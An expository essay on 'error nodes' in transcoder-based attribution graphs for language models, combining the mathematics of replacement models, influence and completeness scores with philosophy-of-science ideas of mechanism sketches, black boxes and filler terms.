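# Error nodes and filler terms: unexplained remainders in mechanistic explanations of neural networks

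## Mechanistic explanation and readable substitutes for neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. These parts are hard to read in a large language model, so researchers often train a more readable network to stand in for some of them and draw the substitute's steps as a graph. Because the substitute never matches the original exactly, they must add its errors back into the graph to reproduce the original model's answer. These additions, called "error nodes", influence the rest of the graph, but nobody can say what they represent.

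*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the paper's graph of this answer, units that respond to Dallas activate units for Texas, and these, together with units for "capital", raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step. The team then checked the graph against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the Texas units weakened while the units for naming a capital hardly changed, and when they replaced Texas with California, the model answered "Sacramento". The result looks very much like an explanation, but it is one of the method's successes, and the team found its graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the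 prompts they tried.

But graphs of this kind also contain error nodes. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports a score of 0.61 for one example graph, which means that 61 per cent of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt and the rest starts at error nodes. The best of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617 on the same measure across 100 prompts. In both cases, well over a third of the influence comes from nodes that nobody can read, so it is unclear whether the graphs explain the model's answers.

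### Mechanisms and constitutive explanation

Philosophers of science have a fairly settled starting point for what a mechanistic explanation must contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Organization matters because the parts may produce nothing of interest until they are in the right order and act on one another. The phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism, so anything that makes no difference to the phenomenon is outside the mechanism, however close it sits to the parts that do. We can therefore look for a mechanism that explains how a model got from a particular prompt to "Austin", but not one that explains how the model works in general, because that doesn't specify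 a phenomenon.

In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation. An etiological explanation gives a phenomenon's causal history, such as that a balloon expanded because the room got warmer. A constitutive explanation describes the mechanism inside the system, in this case that the molecules in the balloon now move faster on average and so strike the rubber with more force. The gas law, which relates temperature to volume, implies that heated balloons always expand but does not explain why. Similarly, a list of a language model's answers to various prompts, however long and accurate, does not explain why the model gives those answers. Graphs like the one for Dallas are meant to give constitutive explanations.

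Philosophers and technical researchers already make the comparison with mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. Among philosophers, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that the field ultimately seeks mechanistic explanations. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend that the field borrow its discovery strategies from the life sciences. On the technical side, the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes its definition of a mechanism directly from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen.

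Anyone who has a neural network's files can inspect every number in it at every step, whereas a biologist may lack the instruments to see a molecule at work. But access to the numbers is not enough to explain what the network does. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, observe that one could in principle describe a language model completely as an enormous composite function, and that this description would still be useless for explaining its behaviour in a particular context. Researchers build readable substitutes because they need to divide the computation into parts whose activities a person can understand. They can compute exactly how large a substitute's error is without knowing what the error represents.

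### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs one new token at a time. At each token position it keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and in the standard design each layer makes two additions to this vector. Attention moves information from one token position to another: it lets the position after "is" draw on what the model has worked out at "Dallas". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the information at each position separately. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

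$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) stresses that this additive form is a large part of what makes the design open to mechanistic analysis. The residual stream at any layer is the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, so researchers can remove one MLP's contribution and put something else in its place.

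Neurons are the natural candidates for the parts of an MLP, but most are unsuitable because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. It cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others, so it uses directions that are only nearly at right angles, and any one neuron then takes part in representing many concepts.

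Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. They add that the methods built on the hypothesis can find interpretable units even where there is no superposition. Extracting readable units therefore does not by itself show that the network stores its concepts in superposition.

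### Autoencoders and transcoders

The simplest of these methods is the sparse autoencoder. What goes in is a vector $h$ from some point in the model, and what should come out is the same vector. In between, an encoder converts $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature, a learned unit that is active on few inputs and that people can often describe in words. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions that belong to the active features. Training minimizes

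$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the difference between the real vector and its copy. The second adds up the sizes of the activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count.

Ideally the second term would count the active features, but a slight adjustment to the network does not change the count, so training has no gradient to follow. The sum of the activations' sizes does change, but the autoencoder could lower this penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate. Researchers typically prevent this by holding every direction to length one.

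An autoencoder describes what a vector contains but not how the model got from one vector to the next, and explaining a mechanism requires describing its activities as well as its parts. A transcoder is a closely related network that takes an MLP's input and is trained to produce that MLP's output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts autoencoders, which reconstruct activations, with transcoders, which imitate what the MLP does with its input. A trained transcoder can therefore replace the MLP when the model runs.

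The Dallas graph rests on a more elaborate version, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but may contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true output of the MLP there. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations as

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell),$$

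where JumpReLU is a function that sets everything below a threshold to zero. The attempted copy of the MLP's output adds together contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first is the squared reconstruction error, added up over the $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 .$$

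The second is a charge for each active feature, added up over the layers and over the $N$ features in each:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right).$$

The function tanh is zero at zero, rises, and levels off at one. An inactive feature therefore adds nothing to the penalty, and a strongly active one adds about $\lambda$ however strong it gets, so the penalty is close to a count of active features, which is the ideal quantity to penalize. The penalty multiplies the activation by the length of the feature's output directions, $\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|$, so shrinking one and stretching the other to match doesn't reduce it. The constant $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

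Reducing one loss tends to increase the other, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A transcoder with no limit on how many features it used would copy the MLPs more closely, but its features would be no easier to survey than neurons. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. For a small 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5 per cent, with an average of 88 active per token.

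Letting features write to many layers also shortens the paths in a graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it would misdescribe the original model if the model really went through those steps.

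Neither loss rewards features for being meaningful, or for producing the right output by the same steps as the original network. Researchers hope that sparse features will be meaningful, and label them after training by looking at passages of text on which each feature is active. This often works well, but not always. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, the group of features under his name includes one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

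### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A replacement model is the original language model with its MLP layers swapped for transcoders and its attention left unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models on a varied set of prompts, excluding those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of these prompts. That is impressive for a model made of readable parts, but plainly not good enough to explain the original's answers. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones, where the transcoders then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. To study a single prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, in which they fix the attention patterns at their values in the original and add each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant.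 The result behaves identically to the original, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, but only on that prompt, because the errors would be different on any other.

An attribution graph is a map of influence inside a local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ carries the weight

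$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

the activation of the source multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Since the attention patterns stay fixed, influences simply add, and the arrows that arrive at a feature sum to its total input before the threshold applies. With invented numbers: if a Texas feature receives 3 from Dallas features, 1 from a feature for "state" and 1 from an error node, then its input is 5, and a reader knows where four fifths of it came from. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Researchers prune it to the nodes that matter most for the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten at the cost of about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, and they group similar features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page.

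Such a graph has the form that the minimal definition of a mechanism requires. The phenomenon is one output on one prompt, the features are the parts, their effects on one another are the activities, and the pattern of arrows is the organization. An error node fits this form only partly. It has a location and a measurable effect on other nodes, but it has no incoming arrows and no label describing what it does.

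## Mechanism sketches, black boxes and filler terms

Biologists often have to describe a mechanism before they fully understand it, so their descriptions contain items that evidently play a part in it but that nobody can identify. Philosophers of biology have developed a vocabulary for these gaps. Most of it goes back to *Thinking about Mechanisms* by Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), who hold that a complete description shows how each stage of a mechanism produces the next, from its starting conditions to its final ones.

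### Sketches and schemas

Suppose a diagram represents a mechanism as A → B → C, where the arrows stand for activities. If nobody can say what activity leads from B to C, the diagram has an explanatory gap there, even if everyone understands B and C. A mechanism sketch is a description with such gaps, or one whose most basic parts and activities researchers cannot yet supply. Machamer and colleagues call the missing pieces black boxes. What counts as basic depends on the field. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules, ions and the bonds between them, and leaving out the quantum mechanics of the bonds does not make their explanations sketches.

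A mechanism schema also leaves out details, but its users know how to fill them in. In the diagram showing that DNA gives rise to RNA, and RNA to protein, the second arrow is labelled "translation". That word covers a long series of chemical steps, which a biologist can look up. Before anyone had worked out those steps, the same arrow would have been a black box. A schema and a sketch may therefore look identical on the page and differ only in whether anyone knows the missing details.

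Later writers use these words more loosely. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), places descriptions on a continuum from sketches to ideally complete descriptions, with schemas of varying abstractness in between. He puts complete black boxes at the sketchy extreme, since they reproduce what a system does but reveal nothing about how it does it. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, allows a schema to contain black boxes, whereas Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, associates them with sketches and holds that a schema should ideally omit only irrelevant details. The stricter usage is more helpful because it distinguishes deliberate omissions from gaps in knowledge.

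The idea of a sketch is older than this literature. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), Hempel took a scientific explanation to be an argument that derives what happened, with certainty or high probability, from laws and particular facts. An explanation sketch gives only the general outlines of such an argument and leaves later work to make them precise. It therefore lacks a proper statement of laws and facts, rather than the parts and activities missing from a sketch in Craver's sense.

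Hempel also saw that some omissions matter more than others. If we say that a lump of butter melted because someone put it in a hot pan, we leave out the laws about butter and heat, which everyone takes for granted. He thought this kind of incompleteness rather harmless. He worried more about accounts that explain less than they appear to, such as Freud's explanation of one of his own slips. Freud, just back from holiday and short of patients, wrote "October 20th" in his notes in September. He attributed the slip to a wish that a patient due on that October date had already come. But even if we grant Freud's theory, it implies only that he would make some slip that expressed the wish, not that he would make this particular one.

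### Filler terms

A single word can also hide a gap in an explanation, which makes the gap much harder to notice than if a diagram marked it with an empty box or a question mark. Craver calls such words filler terms, and lists "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". Each indicates that some activity takes place without specifying which. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, give an extreme case in which someone who is asked how the hippocampus encodes memories replies that it has a memory-encoding function. The reply sounds like a finding about the brain but only repeats what the questioner already knew.

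Most uses of these words are not so empty, and Craver does not object to the words themselves. He considers black boxes, question marks and filler terms harmless if their users acknowledge them and either use them as placeholders for future work or can replace them with some part, property, activity or mechanism that the science already understands. "Coding" in DNA is harmless for the second reason, since any biologist can say what it stands for. A filler term becomes a barrier to progress when it hides a failure of understanding. People then forget that the word was provisional and believe they understand a process they have only named.

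The rule therefore depends on how people use a term as well as on what it means. A word in a diagram may be harmless to the researcher who drew it but harmful in a textbook that reprints the diagram without her caveats. Diagrams make the mistake easier because, as Craver remarks, one can draw anything as boxes and arrows. A box containing a filler term looks just like a box for a known part, and an arrow may conceal a crucial process that is unknown.

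The word "channel" began as a filler term and later acquired content. A nerve impulse is a brief change in the voltage across a neuron's membrane. When Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their mathematical model of it in 1952, they knew that the membrane briefly becomes permeable to sodium and potassium ions, but not how. In the next decade some physiologists began to speak of ions passing through channels, but for years their colleagues accepted the word only as a name for whatever let the ions through. Bertil Hille, whom Craver quotes, recalled that at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no implications about mechanism. These declarations kept the word harmless by Craver's rule, because they reminded everyone that it was provisional.

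Biologists have since filled the gap. In Machamer and colleagues' account, the sodium channel is a membrane protein that includes a helix with evenly spaced positive charges. A change in voltage repels these charges and turns the helix, which opens a pore. Part of the protein then moves in to line the pore, and the arrangement of charges on this lining makes the channel selective for sodium. Anyone who says "channel" today can replace the word with a description like this.

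### Completeness and evidence

How much a description of a mechanism includes is separate from how well the evidence supports it, so a sketch can be well established and a complete description tentative. Craver calls a loosely constrained conjecture about how a mechanism might work a how-possibly model. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organization that in fact produce the phenomenon, and how-plausibly models lie in between. Weiskopf argues that this scale must be one of evidence, although Craver's wording suggests one of truth. A conjecture that happens to be true is still a how-possibly model until somebody has reason to prefer it to its rivals. In practice, as Povich points out, researchers can turn a how-possibly model into a how-actually model by testing it, without changing it, whereas completing a sketch requires changing it.

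Research on protein synthesis in the 1950s produced a well-supported description with a large gap, and then one that filled the gap but was wrong. A protein is a chain of amino acids in a specific order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed where the energy for joining the amino acids comes from and which particles in the cell they are joined in, and biochemists had good evidence for both. But the diagram didn't show what determines the order of the amino acids, so Machamer and colleagues classify it as an incomplete sketch.

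A year later James Watson proposed a way to order the amino acids, adapting an idea from the physicist George Gamow. He suggested that RNA has holes of different shapes along its length, and that each kind of amino acid fits a different hole. The sequence of bases would determine the order of the holes, and so the order of the amino acids. The proposal supplied the step that Zamecnik's diagram lacked, and it agreed with the evidence that RNA was involved. Biologists then found that ribosomal RNA, which makes up most of a cell's RNA, varies very little between species whose DNA varies a great deal. Holes that were so alike could hardly produce such different proteins. The actual mechanism involves another kind of RNA, messenger RNA, whose bases form hydrogen bonds with those of the molecules that deliver the amino acids.

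Machamer and colleagues add that the mistaken proposal still made protein synthesis intelligible, because it showed how a cell could do it. Feeling that one understands something is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is correct.

Computer simulations can be even more complete and have even less evidence behind them. A program must specify every step to run, so it may have no gaps at all. Craver mentions simulations of vision written in the programming language LISP. Their programmers need not suppose that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. Such a program is a fully detailed conjecture about how the brain works.

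The description of channels advanced along the two scales at different times. Hille and his colleagues first gave the word "channel" some content by assuming that ions pass through water-filled pores, that the pores belong to proteins, that sodium and potassium have separate pores, and that gates open and close them. This made the description more complete, but it was still largely conjecture. The evidence came as biochemists isolated and sequenced the proteins, and as physiologists recorded currents through single channels and blocked channels with drugs. Craver uses this history to draw up criteria for telling real parts from useful fictions. A real part has a stable set of properties, and researchers can detect it with several independent methods and use it to change other things in the mechanism. It must also exist under the conditions in question and make a difference to the phenomenon.

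Weiskopf also objects that the scale of completeness itself lumps together descriptions that merely lack detail and descriptions that are false. A model that divides the hippocampus into three regions, without describing the cells in them, is coarse but correct. It is a mistake, however, to leave out a part that contributes to the mechanism or include one that doesn't exist. "Sketch" might seem to fit all of these cases. The objection is a good one, and it applies even to descriptions that mark their gaps openly, since what they say about the rest of the mechanism may still be wrong.

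### Functional analyses as sketches

Psychologists often explain an ability by breaking it into simpler abilities, without saying what in the brain is responsible for each. For instance, they might explain a child's ability to do division in terms of the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. Philosophers call this functional analysis, and many of them regard it as a different kind of explanation from the mechanistic kind. Piccinini and Craver, in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), argue that functional analyses are really mechanism sketches, which omit some of the structural aspects of a mechanism. Once researchers supply these, the analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation. According to Povich, one of their reasons is that functions and structures constrain each other. Not every structure can perform a given function, so even a purely functional account gives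 some information about the parts.

The philosopher Shapiro has objected that some functional analyses have no gap to fill. His example, as described in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025), is an experiment that the psychologist Sternberg published in 1969. Participants saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. They then had to say whether the test number had been on the list. They took equally long whether it had or not. If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they would on average have answered faster when there was one. Sternberg concluded that they checked the test number against the whole list every time. This explains why the two response times were the same, and it is hard to see what a description of the neurons would add.

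Rumana accepts the objection for questions of this form, which ask why one thing happened rather than another, and for explanations of general types of behaviour. Piccinini and Craver's argument works better for a single piece of behaviour taken as a whole, because everything that made a difference to it is then relevant, including the structures involved. This division seems fair, since Sternberg's account completely answers his question about response times but is only a sketch of what went on in a participant's brain when the test number appeared.

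### Ideal and pragmatic completeness

Craver calls a description of a mechanism ideally complete if it includes all the mechanism's relevant features: its parts, their properties and activities, and their organization. He calls it pragmatically complete if it meets the demands implicit in the context in which someone asks for the explanation. Few descriptions, if any, are ideally complete, since they would have to cover everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Craver thinks such a description would be far too unwieldy to enlighten anyone.

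Even an ideally complete description of a mechanism can omit details that make no difference to what is being explained. A description of a nerve impulse, for example, could omit the neuron's DNA, which doesn't affect the impulse's shape. The description also doesn't have to explain every item it includes. Hempel had already considered requiring such explanations, a standard he called explanatory closure, and rejected it because each explanation would need another, without end.

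For Craver, context determines only what needs explaining and how much detail is enough. Whether a given fact is relevant to that is then an objective question. Pragmatic completeness therefore does not make explanation a matter of taste, even though a person who asks for little is easy to satisfy.

One term in Hodgkin and Huxley's model is pragmatically complete for some questions and not for others. Their equation gives the total current across the membrane as

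$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V-V_K) + G_{Na}m^3h\,(V-V_{Na}) + G_l(V-V_l),$$

where $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The next two are the potassium and sodium currents, in which $n$, $m$ and $h$ vary with voltage and time. The last is the "leakage current", which Craver describes as a sum of smaller currents for other ions. In each of these last three terms, $G$ is a maximum conductance, a measure of how easily the ions can cross, and the $V$ with a subscript is the voltage at which that current falls to zero.

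Lumping the smaller currents together need not introduce any error. Suppose that each of the other ions has a constant conductance $g_i$, and that its own current is zero at the voltage $V_i$. Then

$$\sum_i g_i(V-V_i) = G_l(V-V_l), \qquad G_l=\sum_i g_i, \qquad V_l=\frac{\sum_i g_iV_i}{G_l}.$$

The single term has the same effect on the membrane's voltage as all the separate currents combined, however many there are. The total is therefore enough to work out how the leakage affects the shape of the impulse.

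But nobody can work backwards from the total to the separate currents, because many combinations of ions would give the same $G_l$ and $V_l$. Suppose an experimenter changes the concentration of one of these ions outside the cell, and so changes that ion's $V_i$. The leakage current will change by an amount that depends on the ion's share of the total conductance. The equation doesn't include that share, so the leakage term is a gap when the question is about this experiment.

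Even so, "leakage" was never as empty a term as "channel" was in 1965. Physiologists knew that the leakage current consisted of ions crossing a membrane, and lacked only a breakdown of how much each kind of ion contributed. The error nodes in an attribution graph are also exact totals, but nobody has yet identified what they are totals of.

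## How error nodes are built and measured

An error node is the output of an MLP minus the output of the transcoder that replaces it. When researchers add this difference back, the altered model gives the same answer as the original, however bad the transcoder is. This agreement is therefore not evidence for the features, and researchers need other ways to measure how much a graph explains.

### From a replacement model to a local one

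In a plain replacement model, each transcoder reads a residual stream that earlier transcoders have already distorted. To build the local version for a particular prompt, researchers avoid this problem by taking their measurements from the original model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record the input $x$ and the output $y$ of the MLP at every layer and token position.
2. They feed each recorded input to the transcoder, which produces a reconstruction $\hat{y}$.
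3. They subtract to get the reconstruction error, $e = y - \hat{y}$.
4. They freeze the attention patterns at their values from this run. They also freeze the normalization denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its size manageable.
5. They replace every MLP with its transcoder and add $e$ to the transcoder's output as a constant.

Suppose these vectors had only two entries. If the MLP produced (4, 1) and the transcoder (3, 2), the error would be (1, −1). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* computes errors this way for Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google in which these vectors have 2,560 entries.

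Each layer and token position has one error vector, which is represented by one node. The 18-layer research model has no MLP in its first layer, so a ten-token prompt would have 170 error nodes, alongside about 880 active features at an average of 88 per token. With single-layer transcoders, each error comes from one transcoder, whereas with a cross-layer transcoder, a layer's error is what the features of that layer and all earlier layers together fail to reproduce.

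### Why the outputs match

The match follows from simple algebra, one layer at a time. Both models start from the same token vectors and use the same attention patterns, so the first transcoder receives exactly the input that researchers recorded in the original model. It therefore produces the same $\hat{y}$ as before, and adding the error gives

$$\hat{y} + e = \hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y .$$

The residual stream after this layer is then identical to the original model's, so the next transcoder also receives its recorded input. The same holds for each later layer up to the output.

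This argument holds for any $\hat{y}$. If the transcoder produced random numbers, the error would be the true output minus those numbers, and adding the error to them would still give $y$. If it produced only zeros, the error would equal $y$, and the error nodes would contain the MLPs' entire output.

Adding the errors back recovers a model's outputs exactly, even when the autoencoder reconstructs activations less accurately than one that returns only zeros. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an autoencoder on Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to reconstruct the residual stream averaged over a whole conversation turn. When they applied it to single tokens, which it was not trained to reconstruct, its mean squared error was 1.8 times the mean squared length of the vectors. An autoencoder that returned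 only zeros would have a ratio of 1.

The error works like a balancing item in a set of accounts. An accountant chooses that item to make the totals agree, so their agreement doesn't show that the other entries are right. Ameisen and colleagues likewise caution that the exact match doesn't guarantee the two models use the same mechanisms.

Running the replacement model without the errors is a real test of the features, because the output then depends on them. The 50 per cent match for the 18-layer model comes from this test, which is demanding because a single bad reconstruction anywhere can make the answer wrong. A failure also shows little about how much of the computation the features captured, so Ameisen and colleagues use more gradual measures as well.

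Researchers were adding errors back before these graphs existed. The graphs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2024) contain autoencoder features together with error terms for what the autoencoders miss, but the influences in those graphs are only estimates. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for drawing attribution graphs, that the earliest researchers measured influence by removing features one at a time, which was slow, and that later ones used gradients, which were faster but less accurate. With transcoders, influences can be calculated exactly.

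### Arrows from features and from errors

In the original model, doubling a vector in an early layer may not double its effect on a later one, because the attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP neurons all respond nonlinearly. Transcoders replace the neurons, and researchers freeze the attention patterns and denominators. Everything between one feature's output and another's input is then linear, so researchers can divide the input exactly among the nodes that supplied it. The outputs would match the original model's even without freezing, because with the errors in place the model would compute the same patterns and denominators anyway.

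For a given pair of positions, let $J_{\ell\to\ell_t}$ be the matrix that describes what happens to a vector between layer $\ell$ and the target's layer $\ell_t$. It adds up every available route. At each layer the vector can stay at its position in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or pass to another position through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the head's frozen attention weight. The arrow from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ then has the weight

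$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the direction the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target responds to. The formula sums over layers because a cross-layer feature writes to several of them. A single-layer transcoder feature writes to only one, so its formula has a single term.

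An error node at layer $\ell_e$ has no activation and no learned direction, only the error vector itself:

$$A_{e\to t} = e^{T} J_{\ell_e\to\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} .$$

The formula for a token is the same, with the token's initial vector in place of $e$. When the target is an output, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* replaces the feature's direction with the vector the model uses to score that output token, minus the average of such vectors over the vocabulary.

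One error node can affect different features in different ways. Take the error (1, −1) from above and suppose it reaches three later features unchanged. A feature that responds to the direction (1, 0) receives 1 from it and is excited, one that responds to (0, 1) receives −1 and is inhibited, and one that responds to (1, 1) receives 0 and is unaffected. An error vector of 2,560 entries could combine many unrelated contributions, and the graph would still show them as a single node.

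Researchers cannot label an error vector from the passages on which it is active, as they do with a feature, because an error vector is whatever was left over at one position in one prompt.

### Why nothing leads into an error node

Researchers find the arrows into a feature by tracing its input back to everything that contributed to it. An error node has no input to trace, because in the local replacement model the error is a constant copied from a recording.

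The error did have causes in the original model. It depends on the residual stream that the MLP received, since

$$e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x),$$

where TC is the transcoder. One could ask how earlier features changed $x$ and so changed $e$. But the answer would have to go through the MLP's neurons, whose nonlinear response is what the transcoder was meant to get round. There would be no exact division of the error among earlier nodes, as there is for a feature's input.

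Ameisen and colleagues remark that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Suppose that an error node at the word "Dallas" in the Dallas graph helps to activate the Texas features. The word itself presumably caused that error, but the graph would show the influence as beginning at the error node. When a graph attributes 39 per cent of the influence on an answer to error nodes, researchers can't trace that part back to the prompt through the features, though it may still depend on the prompt.

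Holding the error constant matters only when somebody intervenes. Suppose an MLP squares its input, and on one prompt the input is 3, so the output is 9. Suppose also that we have three poor transcoders for this MLP. The first always returns 0, so its error is 9. The second doubles its input and returns 6, so its error is 3. The third multiplies its input by six and returns 18, so its error is −9. With the errors added, all three give the correct output.

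Now suppose that we change an earlier feature and the input rises to 4. The real MLP returns 16. With their errors held at the old values, the first transcoder gives 0 + 9 = 9, the second 8 + 3 = 11, and the third 24 − 9 = 15. The third comes closest, although its original error was as large as the first one's and three times the size of the second one's. If $\delta$ is the change in the input, then the local version misses the true output by

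$$e(x+\delta) - e(x),$$

which is the amount by which the error would have changed. A large error that would have stayed the same does no harm to the prediction, while a small one that would have changed a great deal does.

Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely the substitute's responses to interventions match the original model's. Interventions can therefore distinguish between transcoders that the exact match can't tell apart. In their experiments, the discrepancies between the two models' responses grew over successive layers. When researchers intervene on the original model to check a graph, they keep the error constant only where they make the change. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for instance, adds the difference between a feature's new and old contributions to the real MLP's output and lets the later MLPs respond normally.

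### Measuring influence on the output

An arrow's weight describes a direct effect, but an error node may also affect the output through a chain of features. To measure the total effect, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each arrow's weight and divide it by the sum of the absolute values for all arrows into the same target. The result is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the target's input that the arrow supplies. These shares form a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

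The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ contains the total strength of the two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three steps, and so on. The indirect influence matrix adds them all up:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Arrows only lead forwards, so the series ends at the longest path in the graph.

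A prompt usually has several plausible next tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* includes the most likely ones until they cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten tokens. The influence $v_i$ of node $i$ on the output is the average of the node's entries in the rows of $B$ for these tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

A drawback of taking absolute values is that contributions that cancel out still count in full. If a feature receives 5 from another feature and −4 from an error node, its net input is only 1, but the error node's share is 4/9, or 44 per cent. It would have the same share if it had contributed +4. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead, which would make the error node's share zero in the −4 case. Influence computed from absolute values measures how much passes along the arrows, whether or not it favours the answer. It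 is still a useful guide, because on a sample of 20 prompts it predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct arrow to the output did.

### The replacement and completeness scores

If we trace any path back from the output, it must end at a token or at an error node, because only these have no incoming arrows. Their influences on the output therefore add up to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' part of this total:

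$$R = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tokens}} v_i = 1 - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{errors}} v_i .$$

The completeness score concerns single steps and not whole paths. For each node $t$ with incoming arrows, let $u_t$ be the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes. The score is the average of the remaining share, with each node weighted by its influence on the output:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t v_t\,(1-u_t)}{\sum_t v_t} .$$

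The output itself counts as one of these nodes, with a weight of 1.

Consider an invented graph with one token, one feature F, two error nodes and one output. F gets 0.75 of its input from the token and 0.25 from the first error node. The output gets 0.8 of its input from F and 0.2 from the second error node. The token can reach the output only through F, so its influence is

$$R = 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.60 .$$

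The first error node has an influence of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and the second has 0.20, which accounts for the other 0.40. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and an explained share of 0.8, while F has a weight of 0.8 and an explained share of 0.75:

$$C = \frac{1\times 0.8 + 0.8\times 0.75}{1+0.8} = \frac{1.4}{1.8} \approx 0.78 .$$

Completeness is higher because it counts the step from F to the output even when F's input came from an error node. The replacement score counts that step only if the whole path back to the token contains no error nodes.

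The gap between completeness and the replacement score widens as paths get longer. Suppose that every node in a chain gets 0.8 of its input from the node before it and 0.2 from an error node. Completeness is 0.8 for a chain of any length, but the replacement score is 0.64 for a chain of two steps, 0.41 for four and 0.11 for ten.

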